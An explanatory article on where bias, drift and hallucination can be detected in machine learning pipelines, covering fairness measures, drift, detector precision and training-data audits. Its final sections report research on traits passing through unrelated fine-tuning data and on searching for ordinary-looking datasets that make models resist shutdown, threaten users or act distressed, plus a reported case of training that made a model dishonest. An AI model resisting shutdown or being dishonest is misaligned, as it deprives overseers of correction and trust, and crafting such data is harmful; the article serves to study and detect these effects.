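# Where to detect bias, drift and hallucination in a machine learning pipeline

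## What bias, drift and hallucination are, and where a check can look for them

A machine learning model is a function fitted to data. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples well enough. The pipeline is the sequence of steps from collecting data through training and release to daily use. Bias, drift and hallucination are three failures that can occur along the pipeline. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or depicts groups, or a systematic influence on its outputs from a cue that should not matter. Drift is a change after release in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and correct answers, or in the model itself. Hallucination is content stated as fact that is false or that the supplied sources do not support. Other writers define these terms differently. *Challenges to the Monitoring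 of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, describes both the shared terminology and the validated methods for monitoring systems in use as still at an early stage.

### Two pipelines

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe the stages of building and using a loan-approval model. The lender picks a target population, such as earlier loan applicants in one state, and samples people from it. For each person it records features (income, occupation, debt history) and a label, the answer the model should learn, which here is whether the person repaid a past loan. The team fills gaps in the credit histories, groups detailed occupations into broad ones and splits the records. Of 1,000 records, 600 might be used for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for a final test.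 The trained model turns an application into a score between 0 and 1. The team then has to choose the threshold above which a score becomes an approval and design the screen on which a loan officer reads the result. People who apply after release may differ from those in the 1,000 records.

The other running example is a language-model assistant that answers maintenance technicians' questions from a store of manuals. Its model first learned, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Post-training on example answers and human preferences then taught it to follow instructions. The developer saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The company that runs the assistant may only rent the model, but it writes the standing instructions and loads the manuals. When a technician asks a question, a search component retrieves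 passages that seem relevant and places them in the prompt, the model generates an answer, and the technician acts on it.

### Bias

For the loan model, let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that the model approves, $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay, and $A$ the applicant's group. The simplest measure of bias is the difference in approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

A difference of zero is called demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it as a test of fairness. A lender could satisfy it by approving the creditworthy people in one group and unqualified people in the other. And when the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor fails the test.

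Their alternative compares error rates. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. Approval rates can differ even when error rates are equal. Suppose 100 people apply from each group, and 80 would repay in the first group but 50 in the second. The model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whatever their group. It therefore approves 76 people from the first group and 55 from the second, a gap of 21 percentage points.

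For the same invented lender, the share of approved applicants who repay is 95% in one group and 82% in the other, so a gap reappears. Real credit data show a similar gap. On US FICO scores, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports that 91% of an unconstrained classifier's approvals were right for the white group and 79% for the black group. A finding of "no bias" therefore means little without a named measure. The measures also need different data. Approval rates require only decisions and group membership, while error rates also require repayment outcomes, which a lender observes only for the loans it granted.

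An assistant that answers technicians' questions doesn't allocate loans, jobs or other resources, but it can still depict groups unequally. Suresh and Guttag call this representational harm and distinguish it from allocative harm, the withholding of such resources. To test whether an irrelevant cue affects the answer, an examiner changes only that cue, such as a name in the question or a guess the user mentions, and checks whether the answer changes.

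### Drift

A predictive model estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' performance, starts from the identity $P(X,Y)=P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$ and distinguishes types of drift by which factor has changed. Input drift is a change in $P(X)$, as when an advertising campaign brings in younger loan applicants with short credit histories, but applicants with any given record repay as often as before. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, as when interest rates rise and people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers default more often. A recession may well cause both at once. The names vary, and *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection* (2025) notes that what it calls feature drift is also called covariate shift, data drift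 and even a kind of concept drift.

The lender can compare applications with the training data on the day they arrive, but it can detect concept drift only from outcomes, and a default may take months to occur. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the same problem in medicine, where correct labels are slow and expensive to obtain after a model's release.

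Model change can happen without a change in either factor. A supplier may replace the model but keep its name, or an engineer may edit the standing instructions. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well hosted language models spot invented references, in May 2026 and again in September. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine references in May and 15.4% in September. The paper attributes the increase to drift at the provider's endpoint, the address through which customers reach the model.

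### Hallucination

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word "hallucination" once covered text that the input did not support and later came to include untrue statements. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) separate these meanings into two rules. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and false. The rules give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that is missing from the reference. For example, a model asked for Australia's capital might reply that it is Canberra and that Parliament moved there in 1927. If the reference reads only "Canberra", the claim about Parliament is true but unsupported,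 so the answer is a hallucination only under reference faithfulness.

Distinguishing absence from contradiction can greatly change how many answers a judge flags. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. On the 300 answers from one small model, GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness-style prompt flagged 144 of the 147 that the human annotator had accepted. A prompt that told it to distinguish absence from contradiction cut that to 40, but it then missed 17 hallucinations, up from none. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged only 28 under the faithfulness-style prompt, so the results also depend on how a judge interprets an ambiguous instruction by default.

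Both meanings apply to the maintenance assistant. A checker can compare each claim with the retrieved manuals, much as *CuraView* (2026) compares hospital discharge summaries with the patient's own records. That comparison misses errors caused by an out-of-date manual, because an answer can follow the manual faithfully and still be wrong about the machine.

### Where a fault arises and where it becomes visible

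Suresh and Guttag describe two colleagues whose models show similar bias against women for different reasons. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her co-worker's hiring model rates women as unsuitable far more often than men, so he adds more women's résumés, but nothing changes. The medical data had included too few women, whereas the hiring labels were ratings assigned by people, so adding more of them added more of the same prejudice. Both faults appeared in the models' outputs, but the outputs alone did not show which repair would work.

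The framework that Suresh and Guttag build from such cases has seven sources of harm, which follow the pipeline roughly in order:

| Source | What goes wrong | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data record an unequal world | Learned word representations tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Representation bias | The sample holds too little of some group | About 45% of the photographs in the ImageNet dataset come from the United States, 1% from China |
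| Measurement bias | A recorded feature or label is a poor stand-in for the real thing, or is worse for one group | Arrests stand in for crime, though police patrol some communities more |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | General language tools mistake a local rapper's lyrics for aggression |
| Learning bias | A choice in training widens a gap | Shrinking a model costs most accuracy on rare kinds of example |
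| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the users | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something else | Judges use reoffending scores to help set sentence lengths |

Suresh and Guttag admit that the categories overlap. Evaluation bias differs from the others because a bad benchmark mostly hides a gap that arose earlier.

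Any of the seven could cause a gap in the lender's approvals. Hardt and colleagues prove that tests like theirs, which use only predictions, outcomes and group membership, cannot distinguish certain situations in which the numbers are the same but the underlying causes differ. A check on decisions can establish that a gap exists, but finding its cause means examining the sampling, the labels or the threshold.

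Faults in language-model systems spread in the same way. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents the procedure as current and the technician accepts it, though no single component seems to have failed on its own. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace hallucinations to data, training and generation, and say that gaps in the training data can combine with unstable token selection.

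Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources and found none that covers a whole system, from data preparation to the business process that uses the output. Of the 78 that present an approach or tool, nine evaluate it in live production.

### What a check reads, and the access it needs

Artifact-based detection inspects something the pipeline stores or receives, such as a dataset, a file of weights, a prompt or a retrieved document. Behaviour-based detection runs the system and judges what it does, in one answer or across many. Internal signals fall between the two. They are numbers the model computes as it runs, namely activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. This working distinction is not standard, and its categories can overlap. For example, a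 log of last month's answers is a stored file, but checking it for errors means judging behaviour.

Published frameworks more often sort by what an examiner can access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) both use "black-box" for access to inputs and outputs, "white-box" for access to weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code and documentation. The meaning of "grey-box" is less settled, so the term can be ambiguous in an audit report. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to the prompts, logs and document stores of a company that deploys someone else's model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models* (2026), it means limited access to internals such as activations and token probabilities.

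Each kind of check requires different access. Checking training data or weights requires having them, and the company that rents a model for its assistant usually has neither, though it can read every prompt and every retrieved manual. Checking activations requires the weights or a provider willing to expose the activations, while some providers return token probabilities through the ordinary interface. Checking behaviour requires only the interface and some ground truth (the correct answer or the real outcome) to judge it against. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators of the most advanced models often get no more than interface access, and only at the developer's discretion. Limited access can make problems harder to find. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and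 the team without them failed.

### How to read a detector's score

Two rates describe any check that raises alarms. The detection rate is the share of faulty cases that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of the hallucinated references and 5.0% of the genuine ones. They take 2% as a realistic share of hallucinated references at a conference. Among 10,000 references, those rates give:

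| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 95 | 105 | 200 |
| Genuine | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 95 of the 585 flags (16%) are right, and no other independent tool in the comparison did better. On the benchmark itself, the same two rates make about 92% of flags right, because more than half of the references are hallucinated and there are far fewer genuine ones to flag by mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the hallucinated references, nearly twice as many as this detector, but its false alarm rate of 16.1% would leave only about one flag in ten correct in the first case.

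With $\pi$ for the share of faulty cases, $D$ for the detection rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is:

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

When $\pi$ is small, precision depends mainly on $F$. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies the formula to detectors of AI-generated images at a prevalence of 1%. A single detector reaches a precision of 57%, but a combination of several detectors reaches only 13% because its false alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

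Many papers report neither rate and give the AUROC instead, which is the chance that a detector scores a random faulty case above a random sound one, with 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC is a fair summary of ranking, but it can mislead because it doesn't account for the threshold or how common faults are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.879 for one detector of agents that an attacker has taken over. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, with 2% of runs under attack, the detector raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision also moves between 12% and 4% depending on whether the sound runs are ordinary or deliberately difficult, so a false alarm rate from one collection of sound cases may not hold for another.

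The same arithmetic applies to bias and drift, but a case is a different unit. A case is usually one answer for hallucination, but it may be a day of inputs for drift. A daily drift test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 18 alarms in a year without drift.

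## Checking training data for bias

Training data is the earliest place in the pipeline to look for bias, and it can be checked before anyone pays for a full training run. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do this, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) points out that current rules don't define the method. A workable procedure has five steps: count each group, compare label rates, look for features that stand in for group membership, compare labelling error across groups, and ask what the label measures. Every step needs a record of each person's group, or at least an estimate of it.

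### Counting groups and comparing label rates

Suppose the lender trains its model on past decisions, and the label records whether a loan officer approved the application. The file holds 8,000 records from group A, with 60% approved, and 2,000 from group B, with 45% approved.

Ceccon and colleagues measure representation as the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the lender's file. This difference should be compared with the groups' shares of applicants. If group B makes up 20% of applicants, the file represents it well, but if it makes up 40%, its share of the file is half what it should be. For data with many groups, *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) uses an effective number of groups, $\exp(-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a)$, where $p_a$ is the share of group $a$. It equals 2 for two equal groups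 and about 1.65 for the lender's file.

For label rates, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, use a difference and a ratio:

$$P(Y=1 \mid B) - P(Y=1 \mid A) = 0.45 - 0.60 = -0.15 \qquad \frac{P(Y=1 \mid B)}{P(Y=1 \mid A)} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

The difference is the demographic parity gap, calculated with the recorded label $Y$ instead of the model's decision $\hat{Y}$. With this many records, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12.6 to 17.4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

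Labels can be unevenly distributed between groups even when the groups are about the same size. AffectNet is a large collection of face photographs labelled by emotion. The training portion that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used is almost evenly split by gender, with 142,931 women and 139,922 men. But women make up 60% of the faces labelled happy and 28% of those labelled angry.

### What a 15-point gap can mean

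At least three histories could have produced the lender's file. In each, the officers approved the 4,800 of group A's 8,000 applicants who would repay.

| Explanation | What happened in group B |
|---|---|
| Biased decisions | 1,200 of 2,000 applicants would repay, but officers refused 300 of them |
| Real difference in repayment | 900 of 2,000 applicants would repay, and officers approved all 900 |
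| Skewed sampling | 1,650 of 2,750 applicants would repay and officers approved them all, but 750 of the approved files sat in another system and never reached the dataset |

All three causes leave 900 approvals among 2,000 records, but the repairs differ. If the decisions were biased, the labels need correcting, and if the sampling was skewed, the missing files need to be added. If the difference in repayment is real, the labels are accurate, though the lender may still want to know why the groups differ.

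Repayment records don't show which of the three explanations is correct either. In this simplified example, the officers never approve anyone who would default, so everyone with a loan repays in all three cases. The lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also finds this problem in fields such as hiring and medical testing. The lender can rule out missing files by comparing the dataset with its log of applications. To separate biased decisions from real differences, it would need outcomes for some refused applicants, such as those who borrowed elsewhere.

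### Stand-in features and labelling errors

Deleting the group column does not stop a model from treating groups differently, because other features may reveal who belongs to which group. *A step toward building a unified framework for managing AI bias* (Rana et al., 2023) gives the example of zip code, which correlates with race. Checking features one at a time can miss combinations, so Ceccon and colleagues train a classifier to predict the group from all the other features together and report its AUROC. Across their datasets, the score ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in US employment data to 0.998 for gender in chest X-rays. A high score means that if the labels are skewed against a group, a model can learn that skew. The score alone does not indicate a fault in the data, since a chest X-ray will almost always show a patient's sex.

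The most direct way to compare labelling error is to draw a random sample from each group and have experts label it again without seeing the group or the original label. Where that costs too much, Ceccon and colleagues offer an indirect measure. They train a classifier on the existing labels and ask how well its scores separate positive from negative records in each group:

$$SD = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mathrm{AUC}_{A^+B^-} - \mathrm{AUC}_{B^+A^-}) + (\mathrm{AUC}_{A} - \mathrm{AUC}_{B})\right]$$

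Here $\mathrm{AUC}_{A^+B^-}$ is the chance that a random approved applicant from group A scores above a random refused applicant from group B, and $\mathrm{AUC}_A$ is the ordinary AUROC within group A. Wrong labels make a group's records harder to separate, so a large positive value suggests more labelling error in group B. Ceccon and colleagues tested their measures by adding known faults to real datasets, and each measure detected the kind of fault it was designed for.

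However, their test flipped labels at random, and real prejudice may be more consistent. If officers refused group B applicants from certain postcodes, a classifier could learn that rule and separate the records well, so the measure would stay near zero. The measure can also be high for reasons other than prejudice, such as shorter credit histories that make one group's outcomes harder to predict.

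*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses a model's mistakes to find training records that are probably mislabelled. For each test record that the model gets wrong, the method estimates how much each training record contributed to the prediction. It then averages these contributions over all the mistakes and flags the training records with the highest averages. The test labels need to be more trustworthy than the training labels, because otherwise a correct prediction may count as a mistake.

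### What the label measures

A label can be recorded correctly and still be the wrong thing to predict. In a well-known case, US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

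Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm looked fair when judged by its own label, cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The bias appeared when the researchers compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and lower trust in the health system.

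Comparing label rates would not have revealed the bias, because Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, which made the label seem to favour giving them extra care. Their costs were 12% higher ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they had 58% more active conditions (1.90 against 1.20). In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

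They also trained three new models the same way but with different labels, and compared the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
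| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these labels would have been defensible, and the models perform similarly on most measures, but the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients. Doctors' review made little difference. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked people at random among those with similar scores.

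The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of cost and health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, using the same sample and predictors. The lender's approval label has a similar weakness because it records an officer's judgement, which only indirectly reflects the applicant's ability to repay. The equivalent check is to compare approvals with repayments where repayment outcomes are available.

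### When data measures predict the model's bias

A gap in the data matters mostly because a model may learn it. Shome and colleagues calculated the same difference and ratio from the training labels and from the trained model's decisions to test how closely they agree. They trained four kinds of model on five tabular datasets and repeated each case 50 times with different random samples. When each sample held 60% of the training data, which made the label gap vary between runs, the data and model measures mostly rose and fell together.

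With larger samples the correlation weakened. Shome and colleagues suggest that a model with enough data can avoid some of the bias in its labels. Another possible explanation is that large samples from the same dataset overlap heavily, so the label gap varies too little between runs to show much correlation. The agreement also broke down when they changed the number of features, because the data measure uses only labels and groups and stays the same whatever features the model receives. They advise testing both before and after training in that situation.

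Agreement on approval rates is weak evidence about error rates, which Ceccon and colleagues examined with a different design. They damaged the training records of seven datasets in controlled ways and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. Their main measure was the equal opportunity gap, here the difference between groups in how often the model recognises truly positive cases. The table gives four of their eight comparisons. "Labels flipped" is the share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels that they changed to negative.

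| Dataset and attribute | How well other features reveal the group (AUROC) | Gap with no damage | Group removed from training | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
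| Compas (reoffending), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Removing every record of the disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, both shown here. Flipped labels did far more damage, particularly where other features revealed the group, because the model could then learn to mark down only that group. In Folktables the model could not easily tell the groups apart, so the false labels lowered the recognition rate for both. The gap there was small even though the model got worse for everyone.

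These results complicate the usual advice to collect more data from the smaller group. With 20% of labels flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, although most of those differences were within the variation between runs. The number of records from each group can still matter. Records from one group can improve a model's predictions for the other when the same features predict the outcome in both, but missing records are probably harder to replace when the features differ, as with heart attacks that present differently in women.

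Work on face images gives similar results. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues made 66 biased versions of AffectNet, trained three models on each, and correlated six measures of bias in the data with several measures of bias in the models. The link between group and emotion label predicted model bias moderately well, with rank correlations between about 0.5 and 0.7. Group counts had almost no correlation with model bias across the full set (below 0.15 in absolute value). They were informative only in the experiments where unequal counts were the only problem, where one pair of measures reached a correlation of 0.83. An earlier paper from the same team, *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model* (2022), found that balancing a dataset by gender reduced the model's bias, but balancing it by race did not.

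Even the better data measures sometimes misjudge which datasets will produce the more biased models. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues skewed either one emotion (happy) or two emotions in opposite directions (angry and sad). The measures rated the first kind of dataset as more biased, but the second kind mostly produced the more biased models. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) controlled the amount of historical bias in simulations and found that unfairness did not rise in proportion to it.

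Bias also depends on the choice of model, which a measure of the training data can't capture. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven models for recognising facial expressions. The older designs ResNet and XceptionNet had the lowest overall bias. ViT and CLIP, which use the newer transformer design, had the highest, though they were often at least as accurate. This is hard to reconcile with Shome and colleagues' claim that a model is unlikely to show more bias than its training data.

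For now, the practical approach is to measure bias at both points, as the benchmarking framework in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) does. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more study of how models change during training, practitioners cannot yet work out which changes to a dataset would produce a model with the distribution of outputs they want.

### Following an association from a text corpus into a language model

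A pretraining corpus has no column of labels, so examiners look for bias by counting which words occur together. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) did this for gender and occupation in Dolma, an openly available corpus of about three trillion tokens. The researchers sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. They then generated more than three million texts about people in these jobs, using OLMo 7B, a language model trained on Dolma, and two post-trained versions of it. They kept only texts whose gendered words all referred to one gender.

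In Dolma, female words were more common than male words for only 28 of the 220 occupations, with "homemaker" highest at 84.8%. Thaler and colleagues summarise such figures by averaging each occupation's distance from an even split. A score of 0.25 means a typical split of 75 to 25.

| | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
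| OLMo 7B, pretraining only | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT, trained further on example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct, trained further on preferences as well | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

Women's share of an occupation in Dolma correlated strongly with their share in the pretrained model's texts, and changing the prompts or sampling settings made little practical difference. The model also exaggerated the imbalance, although part of this may come from how the texts were counted. The Dolma counts include every gendered word, but the model's texts were discarded if they mentioned both genders, which tends to push the remaining texts towards whichever gender was already more common.

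After post-training, bias in the corpus was a much weaker predictor of bias in the model. The Instruct model has the same score as Dolma, but the score ignores the direction of bias, and this model over-represented women in most occupations. Some of the earlier pattern remained, as women's share rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. The size of these shifts is uncertain because the pretrained model completed unfinished sentences, while the other two models answered questions.

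Checking the post-training data in the same way would not have predicted the reversal. The example answers still leaned male, 61% to 39%. In the preference data, the preferred answers also leaned male, though less than the rejected ones (an average imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%). Thaler and colleagues suggest that training the model away from the rejected answers raised women's share. If so, a check would have to compare the preferred answers with the rejected ones, because a count over the whole dataset would hide the difference. Word counts would also miss harmless-looking examples that change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions.

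## Predicting a language model's behaviour from its training data

A developer can read a dataset before using it to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Some effects are easy to foresee, since a model trained on rude answers will probably become ruder. Other effects are harder to foresee. For example, training on insecure code has made models behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, and training on outdated bird names has made a model answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases as examples of changes that appear outside the subject of the training data. Before this paper, researchers knew of only a few dozen such changes.

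### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The hardest cases to foresee come from subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

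Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on openly available models, in four steps:

1. They instructed the teacher to love an animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these replies, without the instruction about the animal.
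4. They put 50 questions, such as one about its favourite animal, to the student 100 times each and counted the answers that named the animal.

When the teacher model favoured wolves, the share of the student model's answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although a person reading the training dataset would have found only numbers.

Blank and colleagues explain the effect through the model's activations. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction. They measure that direction, called a steering vector, as the average difference between the activations $h$ with the instruction and with a neutral one:

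$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\right]$$

The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations, the student picked up almost none of the trait from the numbers. When they added the vector without the instruction, the student did pick it up.

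This account also explains why some traits don't transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs didn't make a Qwen model name those animals, and students didn't learn to prefer them from numbers either. Transfer works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model, because the vector's effect on unrelated output such as numbers is largely specific to one model.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The wolf preference was strongest at an intermediate correction size, and subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The table gives the share of answers that named wolves, at the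 correction size that worked best for each training prompt.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The same kind of data can produce a near-total preference or none, depending on settings that don't appear in the dataset. A test after training can therefore miss the trait if the tester uses a different system prompt.

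It is unclear how far the risk extends beyond such experiments. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. Blank and colleagues found the effect only with low-rank training. But Cloud and colleagues obtained it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training details OpenAI does not publish. For a developer who buys or generates synthetic data, it is probably most useful to record which model wrote the data and under what instructions.

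### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

A reviewer might reject a dataset of thousands of number lists on sight. Ye and colleagues looked for datasets that would pass such a review. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. Training on a dataset had to make the behaviour more common, the examples had to read like ordinary post-training data, and the effect had to be hard to predict from the examples.

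They used four methods to produce candidates, each with about 150 questions and answers:

- **Evolution.** A language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, generated data from them, and made small changes to the descriptions that scored best.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A second model learned to rewrite real training examples, with a reward for rewrites that pushed a test model towards the behaviour.
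- **Rewriting by a teacher.** A model with the trait answered ordinary questions, and filters removed any answer that hinted at it.
- **Selection.** Ye and colleagues kept only those existing examples whose answers became most likely when a model had the trait.

Researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the candidate datasets and had another model judge its answers. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the target behaviour when a stronger judge scored the same answers. One of these datasets contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

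Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. For each prediction, a participant saw ten of the dataset's 150 examples, could open the rest, and chose one of the eight behaviours. The analysis covers 168 predictions from 21 people. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did the same task.

| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
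|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight behaviours that the dataset induces | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour that the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues had planned to use the stricter rule but adopted the looser one after finding that many datasets induce several behaviours. The looser rule is fairer to a participant who spots a real but unintended effect. It also makes it easier to score well without reading anything. Since 67% of the datasets induced resistance to shutdown, a person who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain under the looser rule came from that answer. Its 57% score under the stricter rule is better evidence that a model can extract information that people miss.

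These scores aren't rates for ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with effects that readers would not expect. They also chose the 64 to cover a range of difficulty, and a different mix would have given different scores. The study doesn't measure false alarms, because every dataset had an effect and the participants knew it. A reviewer of real training data has no list of eight options and must first decide whether there is anything to find. When Claude Opus 4.8 had no list but was allowed four guesses per dataset, it named nothing close to the target behaviour for 19% of the full collection.

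These effects seem to depend more on the data, and less on the model being trained, than those of the number lists. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. Among datasets whose effect all three of their automated multiple-choice auditors had missed, the share was 53%. But many of the effects are modest, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning, so even an ideal reader of the data would get some predictions wrong.

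### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that some of the training given to the previous version, Opus 4.7, had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. This training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic removed it for Opus 4.8. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic discovered the problem after deploying Opus 4.7, and the business data looked like ordinary post-training data with no connection to the misaligned behaviour.

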